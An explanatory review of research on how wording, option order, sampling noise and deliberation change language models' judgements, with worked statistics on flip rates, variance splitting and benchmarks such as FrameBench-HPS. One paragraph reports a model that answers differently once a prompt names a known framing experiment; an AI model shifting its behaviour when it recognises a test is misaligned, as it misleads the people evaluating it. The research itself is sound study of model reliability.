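# How question framing, question order and multi-round deliberation change the judgements of language models

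## Wording, order, chance and discussion: how an answer can vary

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People now ask these models for judgements as well as facts: whether to accept a legal settlement, which of two essays is better, whether a friend behaved badly. A model may give different answers to effectively the same question. Researchers try to find out why, because sensitivity to phrasing and random variation need different remedies.

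In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models questions like the following. A user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup, and asks what to do. In one version, the investment has a 60% chance of leading to a good financial outcome. In the other, it has a 40% chance of not leading to one, which is the same information. Suppose someone sends each version to a model five times, in a fresh conversation each time, and gets advice to invest four times with the first version and three times with the second. The wording may have caused the difference, or the model's answers may vary that much even when the wording stays the same.

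A language model's answer can vary with wording, order, chance and discussion. A framing effect is a systematic change in answers caused by rewording a question while the facts and options that should decide it stay the same. An order effect is a systematic change caused by rearranging parts of the input, such as asking about a savings account first or putting "no" first in the list of permitted answers. Run-to-run noise is the chance variation between answers to exactly the same input under the same settings. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) applies this definition strictly, holding the prompt, the documents, the provider's settings and the software path fixed between repeats.

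The last source is discussion. Deliberation here means any procedure in which one model or several revise their answers over several rounds, and in multi-agent debate several copies of a model read one another's answers before revising. (A model may also change its answer when it simply thinks again, which is why some debate experiments add a reflection control, where each copy revises alone.)

### The disease problem

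The idea of a framing effect comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of this group.

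A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost matters a little less to them than the one before. This would lead people to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average result, but to prefer the gamble when the outcomes are losses.

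Each student answered one version, once, so the experiment shows a 50-point shift between groups but not how consistent any one student was. Asking the same student again wouldn't settle that because, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. A model can answer the same question many times with no memory of its earlier answers, so experimenters can measure its noise directly. Those who don't are giving up one of the few advantages that models have over people as subjects.

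### From probabilities to an answer

The pieces of text that a model predicts are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single prediction step. The model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

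T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes nearly all the probability. A high one flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal's toy example is a customer-service assistant with four possible next steps, whose scores stay the same throughout:

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
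|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then uses a pseudo-random number to pick a token according to these probabilities. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so in practice the software takes the highest-scoring token instead. Either way, the software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores candidates for the next token using the longer text. One different token early on can therefore lead to a different answer, particularly if the model writes pages of reasoning before its verdict.

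Temperature also affects how big a framing effect looks. If a model must answer with a single word, yes or no, it might say yes 80% of the time under one wording and 60% under another at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the formula gives about 94% and 69%. At temperature 0, both become 100% and the effect disappears, although the underlying scores are unchanged. If the second wording had started at 45%, temperature 0 would have given 100% yes under the first wording and 0% under the second. An experiment run only at temperature 0 can therefore understate or exaggerate a framing effect, depending on whether the two wordings fall on the same side of 50%.

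### Why temperature 0 still leaves some noise

Hosted models often give different text for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. Anthropic's *Method*, a documentation page for programmers who call the company's models, notes that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0.0.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer returns 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives results that are identical down to the last bit. It therefore judged incomplete the popular explanation that answers vary because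 GPUs do many sums in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order.

A model's reply can vary with the number of requests the server is handling. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on traffic, determines how the software splits up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request, for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

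Such tiny errors matter only where two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case where "know" was more likely than "have" on one hardware set-up (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was more likely on another (46.65% to 46.64%). Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices at 32,640 steps when the input was processed alone and in a batch of 32. Rerunning the input alone changed nothing, but batching changed the top token at 62 steps, all among the 4.3% where the two leading scores were closest.

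Long answers give these near-ties more chances to occur. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on competition mathematics at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that short answers, and models whose probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, are less affected. A one-word verdict that the model strongly favours will hardly ever flip for numerical reasons. Fixes exist but slow the model down, and according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the Thinking Machines routines still depend on the type of GPU. Most experimenters who use a commercial service cannot control any of this, so they have to measure the noise.

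### Counting flips

The obvious way to measure a framing effect is to ask under both wordings and count how often the answer changes. The trouble with it shows up in the 80% and 60% example. Each run is independent, and a "flip" means that two runs give different answers:

| Two runs compared | Calculation | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|---|
| First wording, twice | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 32% |
| Second wording, twice | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 48% |
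| One run of each wording | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 44% |

Same-wording disagreement, the baseline, averages 40%. Cross-wording disagreement is 44%. The excess is 4 points, and that is no accident of the numbers. For any two probabilities p and q,

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

and here (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Squaring shrinks a moderate shift drastically. Out of every hundred users, twenty more hear "yes" under the first wording than under the second, which is a lot for a piece of advice to move, and the flip count puts it at 44% against 40%. A 10-point shift leaves an excess of a single point. Even the disease problem, with its 50-point shift, comes out at 62% disagreement between strangers from different groups against 37% between strangers from the same group.

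Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, make the related point that counting flips misses changes that leave the model's most likely answer the same. If the probability of yes falls from 95% to 85%, for example, the most likely answer is still yes, so no flip is counted. They recommend comparing the probabilities themselves where the experimenter can get them.

One run per wording is worse, because the experimenter sees only whether two answers match. In the example they differ 44% of the time. For a model with no framing effect, which says yes 70% of the time under both wordings, they differ 42% of the time. One pair of answers can't distinguish these two models. Running thousands of questions once per wording gives a precise flip rate but no baseline to compare it with. Comparing the average answers under each wording works better because it shows the direction of the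 change. A difference between 80% yes and 60% yes would be clear across many questions, provided that the wording pushes most of them the same way. If it pushes half of them up and half down, the changes cancel out in the averages.

For a single question, only repeated runs reduce the effect of chance. With n runs of each wording, the standard error of the difference (its typical distance from the true value) is √(0.40/n). With five runs of each, that is 28 percentage points, which is larger than the shift itself, so the four-against-three result at the start of this section is very weak evidence of a wording effect. With forty runs of each, the standard error falls to 10 points.

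In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied models that grade other models' output. They gave each item to the grader four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. In one pair, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other asks whether it is "accurate", and both allow only YES or NO. They then compared agreement across wordings with a baseline, each grader's agreement with itself under the same wording.

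This subtraction can make a noisy grader look stable, because a grader that already contradicts itself has little agreement left to lose. For yes/no answers, the excess disagreement can be at most one minus twice the same-wording disagreement. If the same-wording disagreement is 40%, the excess can't be more than 20 percentage points, however strongly the wording affects the answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded a pilot in which one wrongly set decoding parameter created enough noise to hide the entire effect. They no longer interpret any result where a grader agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

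When a model's answers vary little between identical runs, comparing them with its answers to a different wording can settle whether the wording has an effect. Zhang and colleagues repeated a set of their gain and loss questions three times each, at temperature 0, on three models. Runs of the same wording disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, while runs of opposite wordings disagreed in 34.32%, far more than chance would explain. If we treat each case as a choice between two answers, the 27-point difference corresponds to a typical shift of about 52 points in the probability of an answer.

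One possible baseline is to repeat the identical prompt, and Yang and colleagues argue for a second, which is to paraphrase it harmlessly. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, a model's answers changed in 14.9% of cases, but a harmless paraphrase changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias. Repeating the prompt helps test whether a rewording has any effect beyond chance, while paraphrasing it helps test whether that effect is larger than any other edit would produce. A claim that loss wording itself makes models cautious needs both baselines.

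### Splitting the variance

Statisticians have a standard tool for dividing variation between causes, the law of total variance. Write Y for the answer, with yes as 1 and no as 0, and W for the wording:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | W)] + Var(E[Y | W])

The total variance equals the average variance within each wording plus the variance between the wordings' averages. Wang uses the same law, with questions in place of wordings, to separate the noise in repeated answers from the differences between questions. When two models are given the same test, the noise in repeated answers is usually larger than the differences between questions.

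If a model answers yes with probability p, the variance of its answer is p(1 − p). In the example, p is 0.8 under the first wording and 0.6 under the second, so the variances are 0.16 and 0.24, which average 0.20. Each probability is 0.1 from the overall average of 0.7, so the variance component for wording is 0.1², or 0.01. Adding the two gives a total variance of 0.21, which matches 0.7 × 0.3 for the pooled answers. Wording therefore accounts for just under 5% of the total variance.

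That figure is easy to misread in the same way as the flip count, and for the same reason: variances are squares. A wording can account for 5% of the variance and still change the answer that twenty users in a hundred get. The law is useful because it extends to more sources of variation, and some experiments split the total between the case, the wording and the run. But the size of a share depends on how much else varies, so the shift in percentage points needs to be reported with it.

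### Consistency and correctness

None of these measures shows whether an answer is right. If the correct answer in the example is no, the model is right 20% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. A second model that answers yes under every wording has no framing effect and no noise, but it is never right. Bellibatlu and colleagues deliberately designed their score so that a grader that is wrong on every item, but identically wrong under both wordings, gets a perfect 1.0.

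Much of the advice that people seek can't be checked against a known correct answer. Whether to put $8,000 into a friend's startup, for example, depends on what the user wants and can afford to lose, and Zhang and colleagues note that most of their scenarios don't specify this. They can measure whether the advice is consistent, but they acknowledge that consistent advice may still be bad. But if a question has a single right answer and a model says yes to one wording and no to an equivalent one, we can tell that at least one reply is wrong even without knowing the right answer.

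## Advice when the same probability is stated as a gain or a loss

The startup question comes from FrameBench-HPS, a collection of test questions that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 240 scenarios, 60 each about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer disputes. GPT-5 drafted 288 candidates, and the researchers chose and edited the final set. Each scenario appears with four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), each in three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts. The gain wording gives the chance that the action will lead to a good outcome, the loss wording gives the chance that it won't, and the neutral wording gives "the estimated probability of a positive outcome".

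Seven models answered each prompt once, at temperature 0 and in a fixed format. They first gave a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain. They then gave ratings from 1 to 5 for risk, for how strongly the reply supports a concrete course of action, and for confidence, followed by a brief explanation.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). Only 42 comparisons (0.63%) were reversals between "yes" and "no", and all the other changes involved "uncertain". In 1,301 comparisons the answer changed from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and in 681 it changed from "yes" to "uncertain". These changes matter because the wording can determine whether a user is advised against going ahead or left to decide.

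Both of these shifts make the advice more cautious, and together they account for 92% of the changes. Chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction, so the imbalance is good evidence that the wording matters, even with only one answer per prompt.

This effect is the opposite of the one in the disease problem, where describing outcomes as deaths made people more willing to gamble, but the tasks differ. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie follow earlier researchers in distinguishing risky-choice framing, where people choose between a sure thing and a gamble, from attribute framing, where they judge one thing described favourably or unfavourably. In attribute framing, for example, people are more likely to accept a medical treatment when told that 80% of patients survive than when told that 20% die. FrameBench-HPS is closer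 to attribute framing because the user asks about a single action, so the loss wording would probably make people more cautious too.

Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.285 points on average. The rise shrank as success became more likely, from 0.535 points at a 20% chance of a good outcome to 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but it may be partly due to the size of the printed number. The loss wording prints the chance of failure, which falls from 80% to 20% as the chance of success rises from 20% to 80%. The confidence ratings partly fit this idea. With loss wording, models were more confident at a 20% chance of success (by 0.794 points) and slightly less confident at 80% (by 0.138). But they were also 0.194 points more confident at 60%, where the loss wording prints a smaller number than the gain wording, so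 the size of the number can't be the whole explanation.

Three people also rated 140 pairs of replies on the same five-point scale, without knowing which wording had produced which reply. They judged that the replies to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 for gain wording) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23).

Some models were much more sensitive than others:

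| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct yes-no reversal | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.115 |

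These percentages include some run-to-run noise because each model gave only one reply per wording. The repeat test that found 7.12% same-wording and 34.32% cross-wording disagreement covered only GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 32 scenarios that the researchers had rewritten in a more conversational style. The rewriting made little difference overall, as the three models changed their recommendation in 36.81% of comparisons with the original text and 34.20% with the new one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in only 14.1% of the conversational comparisons, less than half its rate on the full benchmark. It is hard to tell how much of that 14.1% is noise because the 7.12% is an average over three models. GPT-5 had no repeat test, although it would have to be several times noisier than those three for noise to explain its 33.4%.

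Zhang and colleagues don't report a second baseline, which is how often the recommendation changes when the question is paraphrased but keeps its gain or loss wording. Paraphrasing would probably change some recommendations, but it's hard to see why nine in ten of those changes would be towards caution.

### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. One was to state both probabilities instead of only one, such as a 60% probability that the outcome will be positive and a 40% probability that it won't. This cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.20% to 6.68%, and the average difference in risk ratings from 0.363 points to almost zero.

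The rewriting works so well because it turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, so the model receives identical prompts. The remaining 6.68% disagreement is run-to-run noise, which is why it is so close to the 7.12% disagreement seen when the same wording is repeated. The models themselves are still just as sensitive to wording.

The other remedy keeps the user's sentence unchanged but puts an instruction before it to identify both probabilities and base the advice on them and on the facts, "not on whether the outcome is phrased in positive or negative terms". The rate of changed advice fell only to 22.83%, and loss wording still raised the risk rating by 0.154 points. The model still receives either the gain or the loss wording and has to correct for the difference itself.

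The answer format may have made that harder, because it puts the recommendation first and the explanation last. A model that doesn't reason beforehand must choose between yes, no and uncertain before it has written down the missing probability. An experimenter could test this by asking for the explanation first.

Someone asking for advice can use the first remedy by stating the chances of both success and failure. This wording may not be perfectly neutral, because the rewritten sentence always mentions success first, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with failure first.

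### Reasoning models and gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models, and 360 people in the United States, choices between two gambles. They found that conversational models, which mostly answer straight away, were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, while reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were insensitive to it. This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

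The experiment used three pairs of options. In one pair, option A was an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and option B was a certain 3,500. The loss version put "lose" in front of the same numbers. Models chose between A and B ten times per question at temperature 1. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs. In total, there were 324 questions per model.

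The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The correlations for their conversational counterparts were below 0.5. Training in mathematics seems to be responsible for much of this difference. The general version of a small Qwen model fell into the conversational group, while its mathematical version fell into the reasoning group.

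In this experiment, however, the loss version changes the outcomes as well as the wording. A 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of no success, but winning 3,500 is not the same as losing 3,500. An agent that maximises its average payoff should therefore choose differently in the two versions. It should prefer the gamble to a certain gain of 3,500, because the gamble wins 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 on average. In the loss version, it should prefer the certain loss of 3,500, because the gamble loses 4,000 on average.

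The score takes this into account. If g is the share of answers that pick the gamble when the amounts are gains, and l is the share when they are losses, then

frame consistency = 1 − |g − (1 − l)|

averaged over the questions. Applied to this pair of options, the formula has some odd consequences:

| Chooser | Picks the gamble for gains | Picks the gamble for losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
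| Takes the sure gain but gambles on losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |

A perfect score can therefore come from calculating correctly, from the typical human pattern of avoiding risk with gains and seeking it with losses, or from choosing at random. Someone who dislikes risk whether the stakes are gains or losses scores zero. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people appeared much less sensitive to framing than conversational models did. One possible reason is that, under this formula, a crowd that is evenly split on most questions scores well. The reasoning models' choices correlated highly with those of the payoff-maximising agent, which rules out random choice and shows that they calculated correctly for both gains and losses.

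### Why GPT-5 still shifted

The startup question doesn't give enough information for such a calculation. The user gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, but that could mean earning $50 or becoming rich, and the user doesn't say how much of the $8,000 they would lose otherwise. More reasoning can't supply those numbers, so the model has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the tone of the question can influence that judgement.

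FrameBench-HPS also allowed the answer "uncertain", which Ge and colleagues didn't offer, and nearly all the changes were to or from that answer. GPT-5 switched directly between yes and no in 1.47% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.21%, so both look quite stable by that measure. They might be less stable in a forced choice, because cases now answered "uncertain" would have to become yes or no, and some might get one answer under gain wording and the other under loss wording.

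Differences between the models explain less of the difference in results. Ge and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, while Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and don't report its reasoning setting, so the settings may not have been comparable. But both experiments also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which behaved much like a payoff maximiser with explicit gambles but changed its advice in about a third of the FrameBench comparisons. The task must therefore account for at least part of the difference.

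The payoff lists in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* give this advice some support. When models had to estimate the probabilities from 20 or 100 past outcomes, most of the smaller open reasoning models made far fewer payoff-maximising choices. The choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, so the strongest models may need much less help from a clearly laid-out question.

However, framing did affect those two models in another study. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave them and five other models management decisions from an existing collection of bias tests. Each model answered each version ten times at temperature 1, on a scale with 7 or 11 options. In the framing scenarios, answers shifted by about a third of the scale on average, or more than three steps on the 11-point scale. All seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people. Across six kinds of bias, reasoning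 models were no less affected than their non-reasoning counterparts.

The study used only five framing scenarios, so the size of the shift may differ for other decisions. But the effect was statistically reliable even when Kraishan treated each scenario as a single observation. This shows that not all reasoning models are insensitive to framing, and that a test for only the human pattern can miss a large effect.

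### When models can read more first

Models often look things up before they give advice. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether looking things up makes the wording matter less. Their four scenarios follow the pattern of the disease problem. Something is at risk (600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of land), and the model chooses between saving a third of it for certain and a gamble that saves everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version.

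Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, with titles such as Cost, Timing and Worst case. In another condition it got no cards. The table gives the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
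| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Each figure comes from about 120 runs per wording at temperature 1, so its standard error is at most about 6.5 points. The gaps without cards are far too big to be noise, and they match the human pattern of more gambling under loss wording.

Reading more cards usually shrank the gap between gain and loss wording, but it's not clear that it made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time without cards, so more reasons for caution could mainly change their answers under loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if wording mattered as much as before. The cards also describe outcomes both as kept and as lost,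 so they partly apply the remedy of stating both probabilities, though the original wording stays in the prompt. Some of the drop in the gap from no cards to two may also come from the switch to a two-step conversation.

GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit any of these explanations well. Under loss wording, it chose the safe option in 60% of runs with up to two cards but only 34% with up to four, although the extra cards mostly added reasons to choose that option. Its results also depended heavily on exact phrasing. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios while keeping the gain or loss wording, its gain-loss gap with cards varied by 35 to 48 points between versions.

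For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the disease outbreak in which 400 people will die for certain. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario. The explicit mention of deaths may be responsible. The scenario's resemblance to Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem, which was probably in the models' training data, could also be responsible.

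*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows how much a model's recognition of an experiment can matter. It tested gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model almost always took the sure option under both wordings. When the prompt did, the model took it 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. The effect was even larger, at 79 points, in invented scenarios unrelated to medicine, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook figures. The paper suggests that the model may have learnt that people are supposed to change their minds in framing experiments, and acted accordingly. Such an effect would reveal little about how the model advises a user who has never heard of the disease problem.

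Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. That finding concerned real differences between winning and losing, so it doesn't show how reasoning models would handle these scenarios. The six models Chandramouli and Gernand tested were all released in 2025 or earlier, and no comparable experiment on the leading models of late 2026 seems to have appeared.

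### The same choice with different probabilities

Counting which option a model chooses can miss a large framing effect. This is easy to see with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, because it selects one of a set of options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the classic framing problem 1,000 times, half with gain wording and half with loss wording, and reversed the order of the options in half the runs.

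Loss wording barely changed Jev's choices, but it raised the probability that Jev gave to the gamble by an average of 34.31 points. Jev chose the certain option in 100% of runs under gain wording and 97% under loss wording. Jev also returns a confidence score, which for two options is twice the probability of the preferred one, minus one. This score fell from about 90% under gain wording to between 16% and 25% under loss wording, so the probability of the certain option must have dropped from about 95% to about 60%, which is still above the 50% needed for Jev to choose it.

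Software that uses the probabilities would treat those two results differently. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that acts automatically when an option has a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes the request to a person. If the probability fell from 95% to 60%, the system would pass the request to a person instead of acting on it, even though the preferred option stayed the same.

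FrameBench-HPS may have missed similar shifts in the comparisons where the recommendation stayed the same, because it recorded only one answer per prompt, at temperature 0.

However, the Jev result comes from one familiar problem. In an edited version, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs, and loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by 10.67 points instead of raising it. The margins of error are around half a point, so noise can't explain either result. The wording affects Jev's answers, but the direction of the effect depends on the scenario.

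### What a choice of words can reveal

All this assumes that a sensible adviser would ignore the wording. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, objected to that assumption in research on people. Two logically equivalent descriptions, each true whenever the other is, can still convey different information, because a speaker's choice between them may be a clue to what the speaker knows or wants.

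Suppose that half of all treatments work better than usual. Doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of those treatments, but for only 40% of the rest, and otherwise they quote the death rate. Bayes' rule then gives

P(better than usual | survival rate quoted) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

while for a quoted death rate the result is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 25%. A patient who doesn't know how well such treatments usually work should be more hopeful after hearing about survival, even if the two rates add up to 100%. In general, if speakers are more likely to use a description when some relevant fact is true, hearing that description makes the fact more likely.

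People do choose their words in this way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if one side of the die was black, compared with 36% if five sides were. Listeners also respond to the choice of words. In another experiment, people poured water between a full and an empty glass and then handed one over. They were more likely to hand over the one that had started full when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for a half-full one. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same idea with ground beef, where "25% fat" suggests that beef usually has less fat than that. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) discuss it for a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, which is close to the wording of FrameBench-HPS.

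The objection is strongest against that benchmark, because its prompts read like messages from a user who is about to make a decision. Someone who writes that an investment has a 40% chance of not working out may be worried, and may be hoping for permission to say no. Most of the scenarios don't specify the user's preferences, so a hint about their feelings is relevant, and a model that replies more cautiously may be responding as a thoughtful friend would. The hint is false because the researchers assigned the wording, but nothing in the prompt shows this.

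The effect can still do harm, because people also pick up phrases from brochures, doctors and salespeople. A user who copies "60% chance of success" from an advertisement has revealed nothing about their own wishes. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling the model that a computer chose the wording at random. If the shift disappeared, the model was probably drawing an inference about the user, and if it stayed, the words themselves were affecting the advice. None of these experiments included such a condition.

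The objection also applies to the remedy, because stating both probabilities removes the framing effect but also most of the hint that the user is worried. Stating both is probably still worthwhile, since a worried user can say so directly and the worry then doesn't have to be inferred from the wording.

For choices between a sure thing and a gamble, as in the card experiment and the Jev study, the objection is less certain. Sher and McKenzie write that "we do not know" whether important information leaks in such problems. In a preliminary experiment, they asked people to describe the disease programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording can hint at a recommendation. Jev's results are hard to explain this way, though, because a hint in favour of the certain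 option should not reverse when the scenario changes.

The objection doesn't apply to the gambles in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Someone who says "lose" instead of "win" there is describing a different outcome, so a model that changes its answer may be reading the question correctly.

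## Asking whether something is so, or whether it is not

Someone who uses one model to grade another's output can ask either "Is this reply toxic?" or "Is this reply non-toxic?" A yes to one implies a no to the other, so a hint in the user's wording can't justify giving both the same answer, though it might justify more cautious advice about an investment.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 models as graders. The models judged whether 1,000 answers were truthful, 1,000 texts were toxic, 1,000 sentences were grammatical, and 300 replies to harmful requests gave concrete guidance. Every item had a positive question and its negation, such as whether a reply gave guidance and whether it avoided giving it. The models wrote a one-sentence reason before answering yes or no, at temperature 0 where the model supported it.

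A pair of answers is inconsistent if both are yes or both are no. The lean in the table is the share of yes answers across both questions, minus 50%:

| Grader | Inconsistent pairs | Lean towards yes (points) | Both yes | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.83 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.38 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.19 | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.41 | 6.6% | 1.8% |
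| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.22 | 11% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.19 | 32% | 32% |

(The last two columns follow from the published rates. They weight every item equally, while the first column weights every task equally, so the totals differ slightly.)

All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models were split. The smallest Llama model gave contradictory answers in about two-thirds of pairs, but its lean was too small to distinguish from chance.

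Run-to-run noise explains little of the disagreement between GPT-5-mini's answers to the two wordings. When Hwang and colleagues gave it identical prompts three times, its answers disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with 5.69% across the two wordings. They didn't measure this baseline for the other 13 models.

### Adding up the yes answers

Across many texts, the share of yes answers to "is it toxic?" and the share to "is it non-toxic?" should add up to 100%, however many of the texts are toxic. Suppose that a grader says yes to the first question for 60% of texts and to the second for 55%, which makes 115%. A text with two yes answers counts twice in this total and a text with two no answers doesn't count at all, so

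total = 100% + (share with two yes answers) − (share with two no answers)

The surplus of 15 points means that double yeses outnumber double noes by 15% of the texts.

Random errors can't produce this surplus if they are equally likely in both directions. Let t be the share of texts that are really toxic, u the chance that the grader says yes when the right answer is no, and v the chance that it says no when the right answer is yes. Then

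yes to "is it toxic?" = t(1 − v) + (1 − t)u

yes to "is it non-toxic?" = (1 − t)(1 − v) + tu

and the two add up to 1 + u − v. If u and v are equal, the total is 100% however large they are. For example, if 60% of texts are toxic and the grader gets 20% of its answers wrong in each direction, the shares are 56% and 44%. Luck can move the total a little in a finite sample, but with 1,000 texts its standard error is at most about 3 points.

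A surplus can also arise without any tendency to agree, if the grader overlooks "non-" and so gives the same answer to both questions. If it did this for a random three-quarters of texts and was otherwise correct, it would say yes to the second question for 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of them, again making the total 115%. It would contradict itself on 75% of texts, whereas a grader that leans towards yes could produce the same surplus by contradicting itself on only 15%. Interpreting the total therefore also requires the inconsistency rate.

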